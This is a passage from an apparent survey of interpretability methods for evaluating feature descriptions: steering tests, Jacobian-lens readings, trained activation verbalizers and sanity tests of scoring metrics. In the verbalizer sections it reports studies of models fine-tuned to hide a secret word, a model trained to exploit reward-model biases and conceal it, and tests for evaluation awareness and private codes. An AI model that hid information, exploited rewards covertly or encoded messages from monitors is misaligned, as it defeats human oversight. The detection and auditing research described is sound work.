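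In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Under strong steering, the model repeated the word "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. The description "the word primary" is correct about what activates the feature but would probably get a low score C. A low score C therefore refutes only a claim about the feature's effect.

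Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts successful steering using AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for its use of the intended concept, its fluency and how well it follows instructions. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Because the filter only removes features, the improvement comes entirely from dropping those that steer badly. This is good evidence that a feature's effect on one neutral prompt carries over to longer texts.

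### Damage from strong steering

The main objection to all these tests is that strong steering pushes activations far outside their normal range, which makes the model predict all text badly. A drop in log-probability may then have nothing to do with what the feature means.

Steering damages the text. Zheng and colleagues measured the perplexity of steered text under the unsteered model, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity was about 6.2 for unsteered text, between 7.5 and 8.9 at λ = 30, and between 11.0 and 20.1 at λ = 50. They consider these values close to the baseline, but that is hard to accept at λ = 50, where the text is 0.57 to 1.17 nats per token less probable than unsteered text. Yet in 80 per cent of trials, the judge in their generation test chose a text from one of the three strongest settings, λ = 30 to 50.

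One precaution is to set the steering strength by its effect on the model's predictions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, following Paulo and colleagues, adjust each feature until the steered and unsteered next-token predictions differ by a fixed KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. They used targets of 0.25 and 0.5 nats. In a trial on 800 features, raising the targets to 0.5 and 1 gave similar results on the output test but produced more degenerate text, such as "purchase" repeated over and over for a feature about purchasing.

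Score C's comparison with non-fitting snippets cancels any harm that falls equally on both groups. But steering harms some text more than other text, even when the feature is unrelated to both. Suppose steering only makes the model less confident, so that the probability of its first choice falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and that of each of nine alternatives rises from 0.011 to 0.056. The log-probability of the actual next token then falls by 0.59 nats when that token was the first choice and rises by 1.61 nats when it was one of the alternatives. The average change per token is −0.54 nats on legal boilerplate, if the first choice is right 98 per cent of the time, and +0.07 nats on tweets, if it is right 70 per cent of the time. A researcher whose fitting snippets were tweets and whose non-fitting snippets were boilerplate would find a gap of about 0.6 nats per token in favour of any description.

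The non-fitting snippets should therefore match the fitting ones in genre, length and unsteered log-probability. For the San Francisco feature, news sentences about Chicago or Seattle would be a much better comparison than recipes. Zheng and colleagues partly achieve this by drawing both groups from the same collection. The same document can be on-topic for one topic and off-topic for another, so a document that steering damages unusually easily can fall in either group.

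It also helps to test a range of steering strengths and report the two groups separately. In the invented example below, the feature slightly favours fitting snippets, and damage grows with the square of the steering strength, equally in both groups. Values are changes in log-probability per token.

| Steering strength | Fitting snippets | Non-fitting snippets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.28 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
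| 1 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| 8 | −0.48 | −1.36 | 0.88 |

The difference is largest at strength 8, where steering makes even the fitting snippets less probable. At strength 2 the difference is a quarter as large, but it is better evidence because the fitting snippets become more probable. Reversing the direction reverses the sign of the difference, which damage alone would not do here. The sign change in Zheng and colleagues' results is reassuring for the same reason. However, Δℓ combines the two groups into one number, so it can't show whether on-topic documents became more probable or just lost less probability than the others.

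Random features provide another control. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, the judge compares texts from the feature under study with texts from two random features steered to the same KL divergence. For score C, a researcher could similarly keep the snippets and their sorting fixed, steer a few dozen random features to the same KL divergence, and measure the difference each one produces. If the difference for the feature under study falls within the range for random features, it may come from the choice of snippets and is not evidence for the description.

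## Evidence from reading activations directly

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to get a list of words, without using any snippets. Applying the same multiplication to a whole activation vector is called the logit lens. Its word list describes the activation at one token of one text, whereas a description written from snippets summarises many texts. The logit lens treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates, so its word lists for earlier layers are often uninterpretable.

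### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) corrects for the change of coordinates with the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in an intermediate layer affects the final one. Let h₍ℓ,t₎ be the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and token t, and let h₍final,t′₎ be the final-layer vector at the same token or a later one, t′. The Jacobian ∂h₍final,t′₎/∂h₍ℓ,t₎ is a matrix that converts a small change in the first vector into the resulting change in the second. The lens averages this matrix over tokens and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pre-training text:

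J_ℓ = E₍t, t′≥t, prompt₎ [∂h₍final,t′₎ / ∂h₍ℓ,t₎].

To read an activation h, it then computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W is the model's output matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a researcher reads the first few.

In a Jacobian from one prompt, a change in the activation may raise the probability of "Paris" because the activation is about Paris, or only because of how that prompt happens to continue. Averaging over 1,000 prompts mostly cancels the second kind of effect and leaves a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

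In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but at intermediate layers the lens listed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the lens mainly returns the predicted next token.

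The logarithm of a lens probability could serve as score B for a one-token description, without a second model. But the lens also has a fixed label set, the tokenizer's vocabulary. Although this vocabulary is very large and nobody designed it around a theory of the model's features, it has no entry for a description like "decimal numbers that give a percentage".

### From tokens to phrases

The output matrix has a row for each token but none for a multi-token phrase. Adding up the rows of the phrase's tokens doesn't help, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* solves this with a method called Concept Lens. In its opening example, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first identify the object as a black hole. At layer 24, the Jacobian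 lens ranks the token "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first.

Concept Lens first takes tokens from the lens's ranking as possible first words and has the same model complete each one into a phrase, with the original text in the prompt. It then computes a vector for every candidate phrase C. The model reads an instruction to keep C in mind, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." That sentence never changes, so any difference in its activations must come from C. With hₜ(C) for the activation at token t of the sentence, μₜ for the usual activation there, and fixed weights αₜ that add up to 1, the vector is

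v_C = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ).

The method ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between norm(J_ℓ v_C) and norm(J_ℓ h), where h is the activation under study. If v_C comes from a different layer, the method converts it first. The ranking also includes single tokens. To check that v_C captures a phrase's meaning, the experimenters split 500 ordinary words into two tokens each, such as "air" and "port", and compared the resulting vectors with the lens's directions for the whole words. The correct word ranked first in at least 98 per cent of cases in each of the five models tested.

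Each of the main benchmark's 2,400 prompts describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of the concept's properties. A method succeeds if it ranks the concept in its top ten at any layer within a middle band. Concept Lens succeeded on an average of 36.6 per cent of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent with the R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. Template Lens, which ranks a prepared list of phrases, succeeded on 21.7 per cent.

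Nearly all of the difference between Template Lens, which uses a fixed list, and Concept Lens, which uses an open vocabulary, comes from which concepts each method could consider. Template Lens's list of 38,400 phrases contained only 25.7 per cent of the target concepts. Concept Lens proposed the target for an average of 44 per cent of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 62 per cent with the R-lens. When the target was among the candidates, all three methods ranked it in the top ten 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

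However, the model that proposes the phrases can read the prompt, so it may work out the concept from the text and not from the activation. When it proposed phrases without any tokens from the R-lens, it still found the target for an average of 54 per cent of prompts. The candidates can also be ranked without the activation, by their mean log-probability per token as continuations of the text. Where the target was among the candidates, this ranking put it in the top ten for 71 to 88 per cent of prompts, against 85 to 98 per cent for Concept Lens. The activation added little to the text on the three largest models, where the gap was only 2 to 4 percentage points even though Concept Lens could use its best layer for each prompt and log-probability gave a single ranking.

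A further control showed that the ranking depends on the activation. The prompts come in pairs that ask for the same property of different concepts. Replacing a prompt's activation with its partner's, while keeping the candidates fixed, cut the share of targets in the top ten from 61–88 per cent to 1–11 per cent. The vectors also affect the model's answers. Removing one concept's direction and adding its partner's brought the partner's answer into the model's top ten predictions in 28–61 per cent of trials, compared with 2–5 per cent for random directions.

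### Verbalizers trained to answer questions

Concept Lens returns short phrases, whereas a verbalizer, a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in text, can return whole sentences. Patchscopes, an early verbalizer method, needs no training. It inserts an activation into an unfinished sentence such as "The official currency of …" and uses a copy of the model to complete it. The results are unreliable, partly because activations from the middle of the model differ greatly from the word vectors that the copy normally receives.

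Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained the copy for the job. Each training example combines an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, with an unrelated request, such as "What color is the sky?" OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about the model's behaviour, for instance that it will talk like a pirate. The 16,732 examples comprise 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 cases in which the prompt supplies some information. The verbalizer receives activations from layer 15 of the target model, Llama 3 8B, and training maximises

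log p(answer | activations, question).

In some examples, Pan and colleagues withheld the activations of the instruction so that the verbalizer could not learn to copy the instruction from them. The activations of the request still contain some information about the instruction, through attention.

In one test, the target had a hidden instruction to impersonate a famous person while answering everyday requests. The verbalizer described the persona from the activations on the user's messages, and GPT-4 matched the description to a list of 25 names. This identified every persona on an easy list and 92 per cent on a harder list of only scientists. GPT-4 alone, given the full conversation including the replies, scored 2.7 percentage points lower on the easy list and 18.7 points lower on the hard one. In a second test, the verbalizer answered questions about the subject of a phrase, such as a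 country's currency or an athlete's sport. Its accuracy averaged 70 per cent over six kinds of question, compared with 38 per cent for linear probes trained on each question and 32 per cent for Patchscopes.

In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, which are trained on a wider mix of data. Besides the persona and goal questions from LatentQA, the training set includes seven classification datasets rewritten as yes/no questions, such as whether a text is positive in tone. It also includes a task that needs no labels, predicting the words before or after the token an activation came from. Training is again ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, and performance improved as Anthropic added more data and more kinds of tasks.

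Anthropic tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. One of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it, even when asked. Anthropic gave the oracle the activation at the token that introduces the assistant's reply and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, although they had been trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. On the remaining task, ordinary prompting could reveal the secret and worked better than the oracle.

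### Natural language autoencoders

Question-and-answer training needs examples whose answers somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation x into an explanation z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation R(z). The objective is to minimise

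E‖x − R(z)‖²,

so a good explanation is one from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. An SAE has a similar objective, but its middle layer is a list of unit strengths, and here it is a few paragraphs of English.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that untrained copies produced nonsense, so they first fine-tuned the copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might attend to at the end of a passage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that give a low reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to where it started. About 95 per cent of the training text resembles pre-training data, and no example needs a correct answer.

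The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖x − R(z)‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. It rose from 0.3–0.4 after fine-tuning to 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on tests with known answers rose too, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent.

Two models trained together might develop a private code, in which words don't have their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the explained variance only slightly, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

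Individual statements are much less reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation included a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

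Training also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and each explanation is about 500 tokens long.

### Scoring a given hypothesis

All three kinds of verbalizer write their own text, but a verbalizer also assigns a log-probability to any text put in front of it. It could therefore score a description that came from somewhere else. With xᵢ for the activation from the i-th activating snippet and x₀ for a neutral activation, the score of a hypothesis h would be

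(1/n) Σᵢ [log p(h | xᵢ) − log p(h | x₀)].

This is score B with an activation in place of the snippet, and none of the three projects reports it. As in score B, the subtraction removes the description's prior probability.

Pan and colleagues come closest, because their training maximises the first term. They also use it to steer the target model, by choosing a question and an answer, such as one describing the model as an unbiased person, and changing the target model's weights to raise the log-probability the verbalizer gives that answer. The average log-likelihood gap between stereotyped sentences and minimally different ones without the stereotype fell from 4.05 to 3.70 as a result. The log-probability of a chosen text therefore carries some information about what the model will do, but Pan and colleagues did not use it to compare rival descriptions of a feature.

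The average activation over a corpus is a safer choice of neutral activation than an empty slot. The verbalizer was not trained on empty slots, so the change in log-probability might reflect only that.

A more serious difficulty is that an activation contains many features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verbalizer assigns "numbers used as percentages" a log-probability of −16.0 given the average activation and −10.5 given the activation at the percent sign in "profits rose 9.6%". Some of this 5.5-nat gain may come from other features that respond to business news or to digits. To check, the researcher can remove the feature's direction from the activation and score the description again. If the log-probability falls only to −11.0, the feature accounts for 0.5 of the 5.5 nats, and most of the gain comes from the rest of the activation. This comparison is similar to the removal test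 in score C, but it measures what the verbalizer can recover from the activation rather than how the model uses it.

The wording of the hypothesis should match what the verbalizer has learned to write. Activation Oracles were trained on yes/no questions, so the log-probability of "yes" after "Is this text about percentages?" is a natural score for them. A natural language autoencoder writes several paragraphs in a set style, and it might give almost any short phrase a very low probability. Another way to test the hypothesis is to add it to one of the autoencoder's explanations and see whether the reconstruction improves. Phrasing matters even for question-answering models. In those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by as much as ten points in either direction.

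### Restating the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, argue that much of the evidence for verbalizers is weaker than it looks. A researcher who inspects a model already has its input text, so a verbalizer is useful only if it conveys information about the model's internal state that nobody could get by reading the text or prompting. But a verbalizer is also a language model with extensive knowledge. If it can recover "Italy" from the activation, it can answer "the euro" from its own knowledge when asked for the country's currency, whether or not the target model represented the euro anywhere.

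They first repeated the test on currencies, sports and similar facts with an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which received the phrase and the question but no activations. Its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as that of a verbalizer trained with Pan and colleagues' method, while Patchscopes reached 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 0.68 and the verbalizer 0.61. The verbalizer's advantage over linear probes in the original experiment is therefore no evidence that it had learned anything about the target beyond the text it was reading.

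They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. Another copy of Llama answered the questions from these reconstructions, which contained some errors, and again averaged 0.64. Recovering the text would therefore be enough to explain the verbalizer's score, though this doesn't prove that the verbalizer works that way.

The third experiment separates the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, with invented countries, foods and sports, and asked verbalizers about these people. The target had learned the facts, so a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge should be able to report them. In later runs they taught the facts to both models, or only to the verbalizer. The table gives accuracies averaged over six attributes.

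| Which model had learned the invented facts | LatentQA-style verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence against the idea that the verbalizers were reporting the target's knowledge. They were at least as accurate about facts the target had never learned as about facts both models knew. If they had been reporting the target's knowledge, their accuracy in the bottom row should have been no better than guessing. The accuracies in the two lower rows are modest, and guessing would get some answers right because these runs used at most ten possible values for each attribute.

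The zeros in the top row are harder to interpret. To succeed, a verbalizer would have had to produce made-up names it had never seen. Li and colleagues ran a fairer version with real countries and foods, shuffled so that a person's name didn't help predict them, and the trained verbalizer still scored between 0 and 0.08. The activations may also have contained little of this information, since a model may retrieve someone's favourite food only when it has to name it. In the run where both models had learned the facts, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, about the same as the verbalizer. A failure here can therefore mean that the verbalizer didn't use the information or that the activations didn't contain it.

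Anthropic raises a related worry about Activation Oracles. A model may represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing the conclusion. An oracle that reads the same clues might infer the conclusion itself and report it as the model's own. That answer would be wrong about the model, even though it neither restates the text nor is made up.

### Tests that the text alone cannot pass

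The secret-word experiment is a good reply to both halves of the objection. The word was in the target's fine-tuned weights, and the oracle had trained only on the original model, so unless the prompt gave the word away, the oracle could get it only from the activation. The contrast with the invented biographies probably has to do with what the activations contain. Representing the secret word as soon as a reply begins is useful to a model that must hint at it in every reply, while a person's favourite food is one fact among hundreds.

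Li and colleagues' results also suggest that trained verbalizers make some use of the activations. When they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations from layer 15, its average accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.61 for a Llama verbalizer reading the same layer. Ministral scored 0.68 when given the text, so its failure must come from being unable to read another model's activations rather than from missing knowledge. At least with this amount of training, a copy of the target model evidently reads its activations much better than a different model does. However, the copy may be recovering only the input text from the activations. It also shares the target's knowledge, which makes it harder to tell whether an answer draws on the target's knowledge or the copy's own.

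Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check that the question-answering verbalizers lack. An explanation the verbalizer made up from its own knowledge should help little in rebuilding the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time from the explanations. Removing true claims about the text increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones did, and removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated false claims. These differences appeared only on average and were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

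Scoring explanations by reconstruction doesn't prevent them from restating the text, though. The activation is a function of the text, so a verbatim copy of the passage would let the reconstructor recover the activation very well, and the explanations do sometimes quote the input. An explanation can't copy all of a passage longer than itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that describing the model's processing may then be a better use of the limited space. That is plausible, but a high fraction of variance explained doesn't establish it.

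They also edited explanations to test their causal effect. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The experimenters replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout, along with "habit" and "carrots", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference,

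R(edited z) − R(original z),

at that one token. With strong enough steering the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were garbled.

Adding a mouse direction might make any model write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired output, so it must have worked through the model's representation of the reward. But the behaviour is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente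 and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. The steering direction depends only on the two texts, so a person who guessed that the model was planning to write "rabbit" could have written a similar explanation and perhaps obtained a similar direction. The results show that the words correspond to something the model uses, but they can't show that the verbalizer got those words from the activation.

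A case from the testing of Opus 4.6 is more convincing on that point. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript it replied in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the only obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". A reader of the English text would have had little reason to suggest Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Across five transcripts in five different languages, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned others. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but not the responses, and they later found such data.

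Steering is a more controlled version of the same test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. They added a direction for this suspicion to the model's activations while it worked on six evaluations, and subtracted it in other runs. In all six evaluations, even those where the model never wrote about being tested, adding the direction raised the share of transcripts whose explanations mentioned a test, and subtracting it lowered that share. Since the prompts stayed the same, the verbalizer must have picked up a change in the activations, although the model's replies, from which the activations came, may also have differed slightly.

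Their auditing experiment is more open to Li and colleagues' objection. The target model had been trained on invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, which grade responses during training. It had also learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The explanations sometimes named the invented study, and they helped an investigating agent find the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so the explanations might reflect information about the study in the verbalizer's own weights rather than in the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the secret. The explanations would be stronger evidence about a particular activation if a verbalizer built from the original model, before it learned about the study, also produced them.

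Li and colleagues propose a test that would separate the two sources, and it fits scoring by log-probability well. It uses inputs on which the target and the verbalizer's underlying model give different answers. Let h₁ be the target's answer and h₂ the other model's. The verbalizer reads the target's activation x and, for comparison, the activation x′ that its own underlying model produces on the same text. The quantity of interest is

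[log p(h₁ | x) − log p(h₂ | x)] − [log p(h₁ | x′) − log p(h₂ | x′)].

Both brackets use the same text and the same verbalizer, so neither the text nor the verbalizer can explain a difference between the brackets. A value reliably above zero would show that the verbalizer had read something specific to the target. The test works best when the target is a fine-tuned version of the verbalizer's underlying model, as in the secret-word experiment, because the verbalizer can then read both activations.

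## Tests of the scores themselves

Li and colleagues tested verbalizers by asking them questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Scores can be tested in the same way, by taking a description known to be correct, deliberately damaging it and checking whether the score falls. If it doesn't, a high score is weak evidence that a description is correct.

### Spoiling a correct description

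Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran this test on 18 scores, covering those used in 19 earlier studies. Their framework, NeuronEval, reduces each study to two lists of numbers and a score function s(a, c). List a gives the feature's activation on each input, and list c gives how well each input fits the description, according to a person, a labelled dataset or a model. In this framework, asking volunteers about the images that most activate a neuron differs from asking GPT-4 to simulate activations only in the inputs, the source of c, the unit of analysis (a token or a whole text) and the function. One can therefore vary the function and hold everything else fixed.

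As in the "stop" example, a description that is too broad can have perfect recall, and one that is too narrow can have perfect precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either. It is perfect only when the description fits exactly the inputs that activate the feature.

The Missing Labels Test imitates a description that is too narrow by deleting a random half of the positive entries in c. The Extra Labels Test imitates one that is too broad by adding random positives until there are twice as many. A score passes if, on a scale from 0 to 1, it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. The tests use real neurons from vision and language models and idealised ones that match a concept perfectly.

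The table gives the share of real neurons for which each score fell. The last column comes from a second experiment, on neurons with known meanings, such as the outputs of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. On this measure, 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

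| Score | Fell with missing labels (%) | Fell with extra labels (%) | Ranking of correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | 0.84 |

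Only the last three rows pass, along with IoU and cosine similarity. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy. If a feature fires on one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs that a perfect description accepts adds one wrong acceptance per 999 non-activating inputs. Half of the accepted inputs are then wrong, but balanced accuracy only drops from 1 to 0.9995.

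AUROC, and therefore surprisal scoring, has the same problem whenever the non-activating snippets are random. OpenAI's simulation score, which is the correlation on top-activating and random inputs, fails even though the same formula passes on uniformly sampled inputs. This supports EleutherAI's view that simulation is biased toward recall.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, and the last column shows why one shouldn't read too much into it. Balanced accuracy fails the Extra Labels Test but ranks known concepts almost as well as F1, probably in part because the wrong candidates in that ranking were mostly unrelated concepts and seldom broader versions of the right one. Cosine similarity passes every test but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The tests also include an unrealistic error, since nobody would write a description of a random half of a concept. However,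 when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, the results were essentially the same.

### The same tests applied to log-probability

The 18 scores did not include average log-probability. The closest was WPMI, a weighted form of pointwise mutual information, and its results were inconclusive because they depended on its settings. The following is therefore a calculation, not an experimental result. It uses the idealised scorer from the "stop" example, which spreads 0.9 of its probability over the snippets that fit a description and 0.1 over the whole corpus. The feature fires on one snippet in 1,000.

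| Description | Average gain on activating snippets | Same, minus average gain on non-activating snippets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.80 | 9.11 | 1.0000 |
| Half of the labels missing | 2.60 | 4.90 | 0.7500 |
| Twice as many labels | 6.11 | 8.40 | 0.9995 |

The average gain passes both tests without any non-activating snippets. Doubling the labels halves the probability available to each fitting snippet, which lowers the average gain by about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however rare the feature is. Missing labels lower it more, because the scorer gives the omitted snippets only a tenth of their baseline probability. Both reductions remain after subtracting the average gain on non-activating snippets. Converting the gains to an AUROC does not preserve both reductions, because it discards the size of the gains, and the AUROC in the third row falls by only 0.0005.

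Real scorers may not spread their probability so exactly, and a penalty of 0.69 nats is small to detect. Suppose, as in the dilution example, that changing the description shifts each token's log-probability at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Over 100 activating snippets of 32 tokens, the standard error of the difference between two descriptions is 0.17 nats, so the penalty is about four standard errors. With 256-token snippets, the standard error is 0.48 nats and the penalty is only about 1.4 standard errors, so noise could easily hide it. Someone should run the experiment with a real scorer, using pairs of descriptions such as "dogs" and "animals" for features that researchers already understand.

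### Scores that don't need the description

NeuronEval damages the description but leaves the scoring data unchanged. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asks how well a rule can do without access to the description.

The main example comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with descriptions and scores. In its fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the activating examples are 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91.3 per cent of them. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

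The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. If the marks in the non-activating examples fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule counts the marks and ignores their positions, so it avoids most of this uncertainty. It scores 0.969.

The simulation score also pools all tokens from all excerpts, so a simulator can raise its score by predicting which excerpts activate the neuron, even if it can't predict which tokens do. If η² is the share of the variance in activation that lies between excerpts, a prediction that is constant within each excerpt can reach a correlation of η. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, predicting each excerpt's true average activation scores 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations score 0.160. OpenAI's files also list the top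 excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity on the first five excerpts scores 0.227, though Chen chose that rule after seeing the data.

The published scores may still be useful, because a shortcut in the data matters only if the scorer uses it. The language models rarely followed the middle-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, though this evidence is limited to 16 stored items per model. Paulo and colleagues' random descriptions scored a median of 0.51, which also suggests that prompted scorers rely on the description. The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data. A small scorer that Chen trained on the stored snippets lost 63 per cent of its score on text cut at random positions. A version trained without descriptions reached 83 per cent of the original's score on held-out stored snippets.

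Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a description. The scorer must beat the best description-free rule on the same items, and its score must fall to that rule's level or lower when it is given another feature's description. Some scorers do use the description once the shortcuts are removed. On ordinary web text cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions of 49 features and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, while the best position rule scored 0.015. An open 8-billion-parameter simulator scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

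Surprisal scoring gives the scorer unmarked snippets, and the baseline removes anything that makes a snippet probable under every prompt. But activating snippets might respond differently from other snippets to any change of prompt, perhaps because they contain more specialist vocabulary. A single baseline sentence can't rule this out, but scoring the same snippets with shuffled descriptions can. This requires one more pass per snippet for each shuffled description, and the results would show how high an unrelated description can score on those snippets.

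*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found, according to Chen's summary, that the corpus and the sample of examples affect scores more than the SAE's design does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports random baselines that remain competitive with a fully trained SAE on four evaluation metrics. So a description can correctly identify which texts activate a unit even when the unit learned very little in training.

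### Features with several meanings

Many features are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A true description of only one kind looks like a concept with missing labels and will have low recall. The fault is in assuming that one description is enough.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that writes five descriptions per feature. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of the feature's activations, converts them to vectors with a sentence-embedding model and groups the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic", responded to numbers and time periods in some excerpts and to indefinite articles in others.

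For each description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the share of pairs in which one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than one of 1,000 random texts. Kopf and colleagues report the best and average scores of the five descriptions.

| Features | Best of five | Average of five | Best single-description method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
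| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 small SAE units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE units | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The best of five descriptions tends to score higher than a single one by chance alone. With ten texts against 1,000, the score of a useless description has a standard deviation of about 0.09 around 0.5, so the best of five independent useless descriptions would average about 0.61. The results for neurons are well above this level, while those for SAE units are below it. The comparison is rough for SAE units because the published formula gives no credit for ties, and many texts may leave a unit at zero. The table supports using several descriptions for neurons but gives little reason to do so for SAE units, which are supposed to have one meaning each.

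When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the descriptions, or the sentences within the clusters, scores fell to near chance, which is reassuring in one respect. But the score belongs to a type that fails the Missing Labels Test, in which it fell for only 53 per cent of neurons in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiment. This does not matter when each description is meant to cover only part of a feature's behaviour, but it does mean that nothing in the table shows whether the five descriptions together cover all of it. The number of descriptions is also fixed in advance, so a feature with seven meanings would still get five.

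Log-probability offers a way to score the whole set, though none of these studies uses it. Give each description hⱼ a weight wⱼ, with weights that add up to one, and score the mixture

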